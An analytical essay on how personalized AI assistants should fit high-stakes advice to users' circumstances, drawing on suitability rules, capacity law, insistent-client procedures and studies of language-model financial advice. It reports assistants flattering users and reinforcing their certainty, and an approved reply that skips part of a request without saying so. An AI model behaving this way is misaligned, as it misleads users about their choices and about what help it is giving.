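FINRA's guidance describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns, which combines two different things. Rule 2111 partly makes up for this by separately forbidding recommendations of commitments the customer can't afford to meet. MiFID II separates the two more clearly, listing the ability to bear losses under the client's financial situation and risk tolerance under the client's objectives.

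The woman's savings show why the difference matters. If the stock fell 50%, she would lose $120,000 and have $130,000 left after the $150,000 payment, instead of the $250,000 she would have if the price held. Even if the company failed, the $160,000 she kept out of the stock would just cover the payment. The plan therefore mostly risks the money she will have left after the payment, when she is 61.

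Whether she can bear that loss depends on things she hasn't mentioned, and she could describe her attitude to risk in the same words whatever they are. If she needs $20,000 a year from her savings, $250,000 would last twelve and a half years and $130,000 only six and a half, ignoring growth and inflation. If a pension covers all her bills, she might just have to travel less.

A simple rule keeps the two quantities apart. Let $W$ be the largest loss she says she would accept, $C$ the largest loss she can afford, and $f$ the fall an adviser plans for, as a fraction of the price. The most the adviser should recommend putting into the stock is

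$$S_{\max} = \frac{\min(W,\,C)}{f}$$

Suppose she says she could accept losing $120,000, but would need at least $200,000 left after the $150,000 payment. She can then afford to lose only $50,000. If the adviser plans for a 50% fall, he should recommend at most $100,000. Her stated tolerance alone would have allowed the full $240,000.

Real advisers use more elaborate methods, and choosing $f$ takes judgment, since single companies sometimes lose everything. The important part is taking the minimum of $W$ and $C$, because an average would let enthusiasm make up for a lack of money. The minimum also protects a rich client who would lie awake over a $5,000 loss, because her $W$ is lower than her $C$.

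This limits only what the adviser recommends. The client can still buy $240,000 of the stock, and the professions have separate procedures for clients who go ahead against advice.

### How well human advisers fit advice to clients

Financial advisers often fail to fit their advice to the client. Foerster and colleagues (2017) studied Canadian households' portfolios and found little sign that advisers had tailored them. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) reports that advisers' characteristics, such as how they invested their own money, explained more of the differences between clients' portfolios than the clients' risk tolerance, age or time horizon did. Clients with very different lives often held similar investments. Clients also paid about 2.5% a year in costs, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than for comparable funds that adjust automatically with age.

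These clients were paying extra for personal advice, but much of what they got reflected the adviser rather than their own circumstances. Similar portfolios can still be good ones, since a cheap, diversified fund is a sensible choice for many people.

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to financial advisers to test whether the advisers would correct clients' mistakes. Some auditors were chasing recent high returns, some held a lot of one company's stock, and some already had a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds. The advisers generally failed to correct the clients' biases and often reinforced those that were profitable for the adviser. They encouraged return-chasing and recommended more expensive, actively managed funds even to clients who already had the index funds.

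An adviser's pay can explain much of that, but it is a weaker explanation for what Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) found among life insurance agents in India, in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*. They compared term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, with whole life insurance, which adds an investment. In the Indian market, buying term insurance and putting the difference in premiums in a savings account could give a customer more than six times the value of a whole life policy. In 60 pilot visits, testers described needs that called for term insurance, and the agents gave the right advice 9% of the time.

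The researchers then randomly varied which product suited the customer's needs and which one she said she preferred at the start. Whole life insurance could be the better choice for someone who had trouble saving, so either preference could be mistaken. The agents responded as strongly to the customer's stated preference as to her needs, even when that preference was wrong. If they had been matching people to products, they would have responded only to the needs.

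The agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable product would have paid a higher commission. Anagol and colleagues suggest that agents can benefit from doing this because contradicting a customer risks losing the sale. An assistant trained on a user's ratings is under similar pressure, though it has no commission to lose. In another of the experiments, customers who seemed less knowledgeable were more likely to hear the wrong recommendation, so catering to beliefs does the most harm to the people least able to notice it.

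The study covered sales agents who each worked for one insurer, in a single country more than a decade ago, and a fee-only financial planner might do much better. It is still the closest human parallel to a personalized assistant agreeing with users when it shouldn't, because the random assignment separates what customers needed from what they wanted to hear.

### What language models do with a client's profile

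Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked whether language models consider a client's full circumstances when they give investment advice. They generated 1,000 imaginary clients who differed in characteristics such as age, income, savings, debt, number of dependents, risk tolerance and time horizon. They sampled the clients to cover the whole range of each characteristic and to keep the characteristics nearly independent, so that old clients were no richer on average than young ones. Four OpenAI models received each profile, chose from 20 investment products and explained their choices.

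Nobody knows the single correct portfolio for a client, so Ross and Lo did not grade the recommendations. They measured which client characteristics the recommendations depended on. For each type of asset, they fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the language model's allocation from the client's profile. They then calculated the share $s_j$ of that model's predictive weight that came from each characteristic $j$, and combined the shares into a measure of feature concentration:

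$$FC = \sum_{j} s_j^2$$

$FC$ would be 0.1 if ten characteristics mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks, $FC$ was 0.78, and the fitted model explained 88% of the variation. Almost all of that concentration came from stated risk tolerance, which carried 88% of the weight (0.88 squared is about 0.77).

Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse. The models mostly gave stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative, and made little use of income. The paper puts the weight on stated risk tolerance at 57–88% across most models. Its detailed results show that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini were slightly below that range:

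| Model | Weight on stated risk tolerance: stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% |

Requiring the models to search the web made the portfolios more diversified, but in the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. The search requirement reduced the weight on risk tolerance for stocks in three models and increased it in GPT-5.4 Mini.

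The models sometimes used other facts sensibly. For tax-advantaged accounts, which included a college savings plan, the most important characteristic was whether the client had an education goal. When GPT-5.4 decided how much to hold in cash, the client's liquid assets mattered most.

How worrying these numbers are depends on how much weight stated risk tolerance should carry, which the study can't determine. A good human planner might well give it half the weight when choosing stocks, in which case GPT-5.4 looks reasonable and GPT-4o doesn't. Giving human planners the same 1,000 profiles would have provided a benchmark. The models also had to answer without asking any questions first, and newer models have since replaced all four.

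Even so, relying this heavily on one answer is risky, because the answer is unreliable. Ross and Lo cite research showing that investors overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and that people answer a single questionnaire item inconsistently when asked twice. The woman is excited about one stock, so she is probably reporting her tolerance at its highest.

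The Canadian advisers projected their own tastes onto their clients, while these models mostly repeated what the clients said about themselves. A client may prefer the models' advice because it agrees with her. She would have trouble seeing the problem from her own portfolio, which would look plausible and mention her age and income. The problem shows only when someone changes her income and the portfolio barely changes.

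A preference that has nothing to do with risk can also make it harder to check that advice fits the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants with a stored note that the user likes short answers. With some models, the note led the assistant to choose for the user, for example between term and whole life insurance, without explaining the trade-off. This left the user without the information she needed to tell whether the choice fitted her.

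### When a life event makes the profile out of date

A user's profile can become outdated within months. Suppose a woman tells her assistant in March that she plans to work until 67 and can tolerate big swings in her savings. In October, she asks for help wording a farewell email to her colleagues. She hasn't withdrawn anything she said about risk, but if she has lost her job, she can probably afford to lose much less.

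*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on cases like this, in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions having broken a leg. The researchers hid 400 such pairs in long conversation histories and asked about each in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held. They also made requests that wrongly assumed it did, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", and asked for help with something that depended on the change, such as this week's commute.

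The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the change affected the old fact only indirectly, as the broken leg does, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized it in 69% of direct questions and acted on it in 55% of practical requests. But when the question assumed the outdated fact, it objected only 14% of the time. Some of those failures are debatable, because a person with a broken leg might still want to look after her bike. Even so, the pattern is a problem for deference, because users naturally ask questions that assume their plans still make sense.

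Better record-keeping partly helps. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that identifies which old entries are made obsolete by new information. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It gained most on the direct questions and the prompts containing false assumptions, but reached only 32–43% on the practical requests.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) looked at preferences instead of facts. The researchers simulated six months of conversation for 360 users, in which life events changed what some of them wanted. One user enjoyed open-ended philosophical discussion until she became a chief executive and began to prefer direct answers. She mentioned the new job but did not say that her preference had changed. The researchers gave 25 models a choice of five replies, one of which fitted the old preference.

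The best of the 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed, but by only 2.7 percentage points on average, so most of their errors had other causes. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4's by 11, which is the clearest sign that life events are a distinct difficulty.

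Li and colleagues' data on real people suggest that an assistant would usually be wrong if it assumed a user's preferences had changed every time something important happened to her. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in two to five of the six preferences.

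If the woman loses her job, her income falls whether or not she feels differently about risk. The assistant should therefore update what it knows about her finances and ask whether her attitude to risk has changed.

People seem to want an assistant to ask when it is unclear whether an old preference still holds. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had annotators choose between possible replies in 500 dialogues across five languages. In the unclear cases, only 8.5% of choices went to a reply that just acted on the old preference. Most went to replies that asked for information, checked whether the preference still applied, or offered options without committing to one. When eight models wrote their own replies in the same situations, 59% mainly acted on the old preference.

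The models were apparently better at choosing an acceptable reply than at writing one. When the preference was uncertain, they picked an acceptable reply from four candidates 82% of the time, but only 37% of their own replies were acceptable. When the researchers told them which approach to take, they followed it on 95% of turns. A developer may therefore get better results by deciding separately whether a question is needed than by relying on the model to ask one unprompted.

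### What it costs to ask

Every question an assistant asks takes the user's time, and answering most of the useful ones means disclosing something private. A broker's file on the woman would contain her income, debts, savings and retirement plans. An assistant's file might also contain details about her health and marriage, and messages she wrote late at night.

Once a company stores this information, other people may get hold of it. A hacker might steal it, or a husband who shares his wife's account might read that she is planning to leave him. Courts can also demand it. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as potential evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. Knowing someone's circumstances also makes it easier to persuade them, as Rahman and colleagues found when they tailored arguments about stocks.

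The duty to check fit therefore pulls against the duty to collect little. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and a developer could easily cite suitability as a reason to collect everything. A few habits reduce the conflict:

- Ask for the least detail that settles the matter. "Do you have a pension that covers your bills?" does nearly as much as asking for the amount.
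- Explain why the answer matters, so the user can judge whether it is worth giving.
- Use the answer for the question at hand, and don't save it to memory unless the user agrees.

An assistant can also give a conditional answer and let the user check privately which conditions apply. It might tell someone asking about a painkiller, "Don't take this if you're pregnant, have had a stomach ulcer or take blood thinners." The user learns whether it is safe for them without revealing which of these applies. This works well when there are few conditions and the user can easily check them, but badly for a question like the woman's, where the conditions interact and people tend to be optimistic about their own finances.

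### How much to ask, and what to do without an answer

How much an assistant checks should depend on the stakes. FINRA's guidance takes this approach to paperwork. A broker who recommends an ordinary large-company stock generally needs no written justification, while complex or risky products call for more. The guidance also says that asking the customer is ordinarily enough, and that the broker can rely on the answers unless there are warning signs, such as the questions being confusing or the customer appearing to lose mental capacity.

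For an assistant, a question is worth asking if

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer would change the advice, $L$ is the harm the better advice would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of asking, including the loss of privacy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the woman's pension would change the advice, and that unsuitable advice would cost her $50,000. The question is worth about $10,000 to her. For a pair of headphones she might regret by $20, the same chance makes a question worth $4, which may not repay the interruption. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the comparison rules out questions whose answers would change nothing. It also explains why an assistant should hesitate to ask about someone's immigration status even when the answer would be somewhat useful.

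The table applies this to four levels of stakes.

| Stakes | Example | What the assistant should find out | If the user won't say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Choosing headphones | Nothing beyond what the user offers | Answer anyway |
| Moderate | A running plan for a beginner | One fact, such as a recent injury | Give a gentle plan and state what it assumes |
| Serious | A painkiller for someone who takes other medicines | The few facts that could make the answer harmful | List who should not take it, and suggest a pharmacist |
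| Severe or hard to undo | Putting most of one's savings into one stock | Income, other savings, debts and dates, as well as wishes | Explain the options without recommending one |

Even in serious cases, a few questions can be enough. Before selling a medicine, British pharmacy staff learn to ask who it is for, what the symptoms are, how long they have lasted, what the person has already tried, and what other medicines they take. The questions take about a minute, and customers tolerate them because they understand why they are asked.

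The candidate principle is that high-stakes advice should fit the user's circumstances as well as her stated wishes, and that an assistant that doesn't know the relevant circumstances should ask about them or give general information or a conditional answer instead of a personal recommendation. Rule 2111 similarly lets a broker explain diversification to a stranger. An earlier test for what a user may settle compared two people in the same circumstances who want different things. Here the test is to compare two people who want the same thing in different circumstances. If one has a pension and the other doesn't, a recommendation that is the same for both has probably ignored something important.

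If the woman asks whether she should go ahead with the purchase, the assistant could begin like this:

> It depends on what you'd live on if the stock did badly. Apart from these savings, will you have a pension or other income that covers your bills? A yes or no is enough.

If she would rather not say, the assistant shouldn't guess, and it shouldn't refuse to discuss the subject either. This would be a reasonable narrower answer:

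> That's fine. I can't tell you whether this amount is right for you, but I can explain what it depends on. If you'll be living on these savings, losing $120,000 could mean running out of money years earlier. If your bills are covered, you have much more room to take the risk.

This does make advice worst for the people who value their privacy most, and they have the same difficulty with a human adviser. An assistant can at least tell them what they are giving up, so that they can change their minds or find the answer elsewhere.

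The assistant asked about the woman's pension because she wanted to know whether she *should* buy the stock, and nobody can answer that honestly without knowing what the money is for. This answers another objection, that checking suitability is paternalistic because the money is hers. If she had asked only how to place the order, as an execution-only client does, the assistant would have had no reason to collect her financial history first.

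Cases are harder when the assistant knows the user's circumstances and they conflict with what the user wants. FINRA tells firms to clarify what a customer intends when the customer chooses inconsistent objectives. No one can satisfy a user who wants big gains, no chance of loss and her money back in three years. The assistant should tell her that these goals conflict and ask which matters most.

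## Telling an insistent user from one whose judgment is impaired

The woman might hear that a fall in the stock could cost her $120,000 and still want to go ahead. She would then be an insistent client, a capable person who understands the advice against a decision but wants to proceed anyway. But the same request could come from someone who hasn't slept for three nights and believes the share price contains messages for her. Professionals usually let an insistent client proceed but slow down when they doubt a client's judgment, so they need ways to tell the two apart.

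### The legal test of capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions on behalf of adults who can't decide for themselves. *Taking capacity seriously?*, a study of ten years of court disputes under the Act, sets out the Act's three principles about capacity. Others must assume a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. They may not treat her as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help her, such as explaining the choice in plainer words. An unwise decision does not by itself show that she can't decide.

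A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to take a particular decision at the time. She is unable to decide if she can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The impairment must cause the inability, which *Dangerous Liaisons?* counts among the Act's four safeguards against premature findings of incapacity. A man who doesn't understand a contract only because he didn't read it doesn't lack capacity. *Unreasonable reasons* stresses that the test concerns how someone decides, not what she decides. Capacity can also change over time, so someone too drunk tonight to decide whether to sell her car may be able to decide tomorrow.

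The ability to weigh information is the hardest part of capacity to judge. *Critical care and the law* (D'Sa, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 19-year-old in intensive care with an incurable disease. Her doctors agreed that she was dying, but she didn't believe them and wanted an experimental treatment that her hospital didn't offer. The hospital argued that she couldn't weigh a fact she didn't believe, and a judge declared that she lacked capacity. She died soon afterwards. Her family challenged the ruling, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected the hospital's reasoning. Disbelief may be relevant to capacity, but believing information is different from understanding or weighing it. By that standard, a user who says "I've read the figures and I still think it will double" has given an assistant no reason to doubt her capacity.

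American lawyers follow Model Rule 1.14, which the ABA rewrote in February 2026. According to the law firm Stinson, the new version replaces the term "diminished capacity" with "decision-making limitations". Stetson University (2025) quotes the draft definition, which covers people who have substantial difficulty taking in or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions, even with appropriate support. That support might be plainer language, a familiar meeting place or help from another person.

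The draft in the New York State Bar Association's *Memo from COSAC to ABA Re Possible Amendments to Rule 1.14* (2025) doesn't let a lawyer step in because of such a limitation alone. The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the client is at risk of substantial harm and can't adequately address that risk. One contributor wanted to drop the requirement that protective action be "necessary", arguing that a lawyer shouldn't have to prove necessity after an emergency. That is a fair point about a lawyer who knows the client and acts once, but a developer writing one rule for millions of strangers should keep the stricter wording.

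A proposal before the State Bar of Michigan (2026) would adopt the new wording. The older text in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.14* lets a lawyer consult people who can protect the client and, in appropriate cases, ask for a guardian, but the lawyer may reveal only what is reasonably necessary to protect the client.

Lawyers aren't trained to diagnose clients, so they rely on signs of impaired judgment. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.14 Client with Diminished Capacity* suggests considering whether the client can give reasons, whether her state of mind varies, whether she appreciates the consequences, and whether the decision fits her long-term values. It also lists whether the decision is fair in substance, but an assistant should be wary of this factor because it comes close to treating a bad decision as proof of bad judgment.

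### When someone else may be behind the request

Some customers understand what they are doing but are acting on a lie. A retired man, for example, may send his savings to a fiancée he has never met. Two FINRA rules help brokers respond. Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of someone the customer trusts, according to the SEC's (2016) description of the change FINRA proposed. The customer can decline to name anyone, and the contact has no power over the account.

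FINRA Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a payment if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so or will try to. FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) gives the firm two business days to send notice of the hold. Since March 2022, firms have also been able to hold securities transactions. FINRA says a hold can last up to 25 business days, or 55 if the firm has reported the matter to a state authority or a court. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers everyone aged 65 or over, but covers younger adults only if the firm reasonably believes that an impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

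A foolish investment doesn't justify a hold. Because the woman is 58, her broker could use the rule to delay her purchase only if he suspected both that she was impaired and that someone was exploiting her. Even with an older customer, he would need a reason to suspect exploitation.

An assistant should also distinguish deception from impairment, because they call for different responses. Suppose the woman mentions that a man she met online recommended the stock, that she has to buy tonight and that he told her to keep it from her family. Nothing suggests that she can't think clearly. The assistant should tell her that secrecy and urgency are common in investment fraud and suggest checking the man's story through a source he didn't supply. Asking about her sleep or mood would be insulting and wouldn't address the possible fraud.

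### What professionals do when a capable client insists

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives firms guidance on insistent clients in section COBS 9.5A of its handbook. These are clients who want a firm to arrange something other than what it recommended. The firm should tell the client clearly that the transaction goes against its recommendation, explain why, and describe the risks. It should get her to acknowledge, in her own words where possible, that she is going ahead at her own request, and keep a record.

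Preferring the client's own words is sensible, because her signature under a paragraph the firm wrote doesn't show that she understood it. The procedure is still open to abuse, since an adviser who earns a fee only if the transaction goes ahead has an incentive to classify a client as insistent. The FCA has been especially concerned about people who give up guaranteed pensions.

American brokers have no equivalent procedure. The SEC's best-interest rule covers recommendations, so brokers can generally execute an order they didn't recommend and mark it "unsolicited". FINRA has disciplined brokers who used that label for trades they had recommended.

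In medicine, the comparable idea is informed refusal. A capable patient with chest pain can leave the emergency department, but the doctor should first explain what might happen if she does. *Truman v Thomas*, in which a woman declined cervical smears, shows why a doctor shouldn't accept a refusal without that explanation. The patient is also still entitled to the rest of her care. If she won't stay overnight, she should still leave with suitable medicine, a follow-up appointment and advice on when to come back.

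| Professional | What the client should hear | Check and record | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial adviser | The firm's recommendation, its reasons and the risks of the client's choice | An acknowledgement, preferably in her own words | The firm arranges the transaction or declines to |
| US broker with an unsolicited order | Often nothing, because the broker has recommended nothing | The order record | The broker executes the order or declines it |
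| Doctor | The likely consequences of refusing | A question that shows whether she understood, and a note | She goes without that treatment but keeps her other care |
| Lawyer | The legal consequences and candid advice | Often a letter confirming the advice | The lawyer follows instructions, limits the work or withdraws |

All the professionals except the broker follow the same sequence. They advise, check that the client understands, and record the conversation, then either comply, limit what they will do, or withdraw. An assistant can do the same, though it will seldom have a good reason to withdraw when only the user bears the risk.

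An adviser's file protects the firm if the client later complains, but the assistant's record should serve the user. A note that the woman understood and accepted on 4 May that she could be left with $130,000 would mainly spare her the same warning on 5 May. She should be able to read, correct and delete the note.

### Why most warning signs will be false alarms

Serious impairment is rare among an assistant's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Because ChatGPT has so many users, these small percentages still represent many people. NPR's *ChatGPT has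 a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) used the same data to estimate that more than a million people discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT each week.

To see what rarity does to a detector, suppose that 1 user in 1,000 has impaired judgment. The detector is 95% sensitive, so it flags 95% of those users, and 95% specific, so it correctly leaves alone 95% of everyone else. In a million users, it would produce these results:

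| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users with impaired judgment | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 other users | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags are correct, or about 2%. In general, if $q$ is the share of users who are impaired, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, the chance that a flagged user is impaired is

$$P(\text{impaired} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1-q)(1-t)}$$

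At OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, about 1.3% of the same detector's flags would be correct. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* found that 26.7% of patients newly admitted to a general medical ward lacked capacity to consent, and at that rate about 87% of the flags would be correct. An assistant can therefore be badly wrong if it suspects impairment as readily as a doctor reasonably would on a ward.

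If the detector's specificity were 99.9%, nearly half of the flags in the table would be correct. Keeping the original detector and running a second 95% detector on the users it flags would raise the share of correct flags to about 27% if the two made unrelated mistakes. But they would make many of the same mistakes, because a novelist's draft or a joke between friends could wrongly trigger both.

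Real detectors may not reach 95%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The clinicians who judged its models' replies to people in distress agreed only 71–77% of the time. They were rating the replies, not the users, but a developer would need similar judgments to decide which of its detector's flags were correct.

False alarms don't make a detector useless, but they limit what a developer should do with a flag. Suppose the response gives an impaired user a benefit $b$ and costs everyone else it reaches $h$. With the numbers in the table, it does more good than harm only if

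$$950\,b > 49,950\,h, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{b}{h} > 53$$

A brief question is easy to justify, since it takes most people a few seconds to answer and could prevent a disaster. Locking a user out of her account or emailing her sister would need far stronger evidence than one flag that her judgment may be impaired.

### Which signs are worth acting on

Asking a user whether she feels able to decide won't reveal much. *Reliability of self‐report versus the capacity to consent to treatment instrument* compared cancer patients' own ratings with a formal test, and the patients who did badly on the test seldom described themselves as impaired.

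Asking her to explain the decision is more useful. *'Radical Interpretation' and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* cites a study of recently admitted psychiatric inpatients whom researchers had judged to lack capacity. Of these, 60% clearly didn't understand the proposed treatment or the reason for it, or couldn't retain the information. Asking for an explanation would reveal most of those problems, but the other 40% might repeat the facts correctly and still be unable to use them. A chatbot user can also copy the answer from the screen. It would be better to ask her to apply the facts to her own life, with a question like "What would you live on if the stock halved?"

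A personalized assistant can also compare the user's behavior with what is normal for her, which an emergency doctor meeting her for the first time can't do. If she has written calmly for two years and now sends 90 excited messages before dawn, the change is better evidence of impairment than the hour, since many people are awake at 4 a.m. because they have a baby or work nights.

Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025) distinguish status tests, which depend on a characteristic such as age, from functional tests of how a person makes a decision. Age is easier to use. Developers first relied on what users told them. OpenAI applied its teenage protections to people who gave an age under 18 at sign-up and to accounts with parental controls. In January 2026 it also began rolling out a system that estimates age from how someone uses an account. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as teenagers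 can verify their age.

If a tenth of users were under 18, a detector as accurate as the one in the table would be right about two-thirds of the time when it flagged someone as a minor. An adult flagged by mistake could also correct the error fairly easily by uploading a passport, though that would mean giving up some privacy, whereas a user wrongly flagged as manic has no equivalent document to upload.

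### A procedure for an assistant

The professional sequence and the arithmetic support a candidate principle. Informed insistence restores deference on risks to self, while signs of impairment suspend further adaptation before they restrict help. For an assistant, the steps might look like this:

| What the assistant has seen | What happens to personalization | What help the user gets |
|---|---|---|
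| She rejects the advice, with no other sign of trouble | It continues | Normal help, once she has heard the material risks |
| The stakes are high and she may not have understood | It continues | A plainer explanation and one question about what she would do if the plan failed |
| She understands and still wants to go ahead | The assistant honors her request to drop the subject | Help with the plan, without any claim that it is safe |
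| One weak sign of impairment, such as a sudden change in how she writes | New learning stops | Normal help and one open question |
| A strong sign, or several together | New learning stops, and preferences for agreement or silence no longer apply | Information as usual, but a delay before any step that is hard to undo |
| Signs of immediate danger to her life | As above | No help with the dangerous act, crisis resources, and prompt human review |

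Risks to other people don't belong in this table, since no amount of insistence makes them hers to accept.

When the assistant stops learning from a user because her judgment may be impaired, a thumbs-up she gives at 4 a.m. doesn't change her user term, and "I've discovered I love risk" doesn't enter her profile. If the signs of impairment are stronger, the assistant also stops following her earlier request for no warnings. It should keep her language, reading level, accessibility settings and medical facts throughout. A user with dyslexia, for example, still needs short paragraphs when she is unwell.

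Suspending adaptation comes first because it does little harm when a user is wrongly flagged as impaired. A capable user might never notice that the assistant learned nothing from one conversation, and the developer can restore everything the next day. If the user is impaired, the suspension can keep a passing state of mind from shaping the assistant's answers for months.

OpenAI already separates the two kinds of memory to some extent. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that record signs of danger from earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, doesn't use them for general personalization, and consults them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On deliberately difficult tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses by the default model improved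 by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that an assistant can remember signs of danger without making its ordinary answers noticeably worse. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some will contain errors, which is another reason to let them expire.

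### OpenAI's examples of delusion and mania

In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In one of its examples, a user says that newscasters can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant says that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences and asks whether he has ever had a thought that the newscasters didn't mention. It neither agrees with him nor offers a diagnosis.

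In a second version, the user says the newscasters are beginning to stress him out and asks why they might be targeting him. OpenAI marks the gentle question as inadequate here because it overlooks his distress. In the better reply, the assistant declines to supply reasons, suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts, and says where to get help if he feels unsafe. His belief is nearly the same in both examples, and the stronger response follows from his distress. Basing the response on distress is a good rule for beliefs that are strange but do little harm.

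The example of mania is harder. A user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, thinks universal truths are close, and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or a loved one, but it skips the flight search without saying so. An assistant should be open about refusing part of a request, and here one more sentence would be enough: "I'd rather not look for flights for tomorrow while you're this short of sleep, but I'll help you plan the trip once you've rested."

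Lack of sleep alone would mean much less. If a new father had been up for two nights and wanted a flight to see his mother, the assistant should give him the flight times. Even in OpenAI's example, withholding them achieves little directly, since the user can find them in seconds. The benefit is that he pauses and may call somebody.

The delay matters more when an assistant can act. Suppose the woman has connected her brokerage account, says she hasn't slept since Tuesday, and explains that the share price is sending her instructions. This would be a reasonable reply:

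> I don't think a share price can send you messages, and I'm worried that you haven't slept since Tuesday. I can explain how the order would work, but I won't place it tonight. Is there someone you trust who you could call?

If the assistant is wrong about her, she may have to pay more for the shares in the morning, so it should reserve delays for strong signs of impairment and for steps that are hard to reverse. A fair delay also needs a stated reason, prompt notice and a time limit, as in FINRA's rule on holds.

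### A contact chosen in advance

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has had a feature similar to the brokers' trusted contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who must accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious self-harm risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a notice, and OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and receives no transcript. Similarly, a lawyer protecting a client may reveal no more than necessary.

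This design deals sensibly with false alarms, because a person checks each case before anyone else hears about it. The user has also agreed to it in advance. But the design covers only self-harm, so it would not help someone giving away her savings during a manic episode.

The feature works only for people who know about it. When NPR tried it in September 2026, ChatGPT did not prompt a new user to choose a contact, and its voice version suggested that she might be thinking of another app. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people who had experienced suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Brokers routinely ask for a trusted contact, and a developer could do the same when someone opens an account.

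Not everyone will benefit from the option to name a contact. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often see themselves as a burden on others and may not want to name anybody. A person whose partner is abusive may also have good reason to leave the contact fields blank, so declining shouldn't count as a warning sign.

### When the assistant helped to form the preference

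The case for deferring to an insistent client depends on the insistence being her own. Suppose the woman has asked her assistant 30 questions about the company over two months, and it has praised her research each time. By May she is certain. She can recite the risks and explain how she would live on $130,000, so she passes every test of capacity, but part of her certainty came from the assistant. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with a model that agreed with people left them surer that they were right, which suggests that this could easily happen. Training models on user ratings may even encourage this influence on the users most susceptible to it.

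English law protects capable people from another's undue influence. If a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, the courts presume undue influence, and the solicitor has to rebut that presumption, often by showing that the client had independent advice. The court examines the solicitor's conduct rather than the client's competence.

Before a developer's system treats a user's insistence as informed, it could also check whether the assistant has encouraged the plan. If it has, the assistant should say so and offer a new assessment that doesn't draw on her ratings or its own earlier praise. That still isn't independent advice, because the same model may repeat its mistake. For a decision this large, an hour with a fee-only planner would be better.

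Some preferences that the assistant has influenced should still count, since good advice changes people's minds too. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that a personalized adviser should reason together with the user to protect her from "value hijacking". It would point out where her stated values, her hopes and her behavior conflict, and leave her to resolve the conflict. If the woman had said in January that she never wanted to depend on her children for money, the assistant could quote that back to her, so that she could weigh her own words against two months of encouragement.

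### An earlier instruction against a present wish

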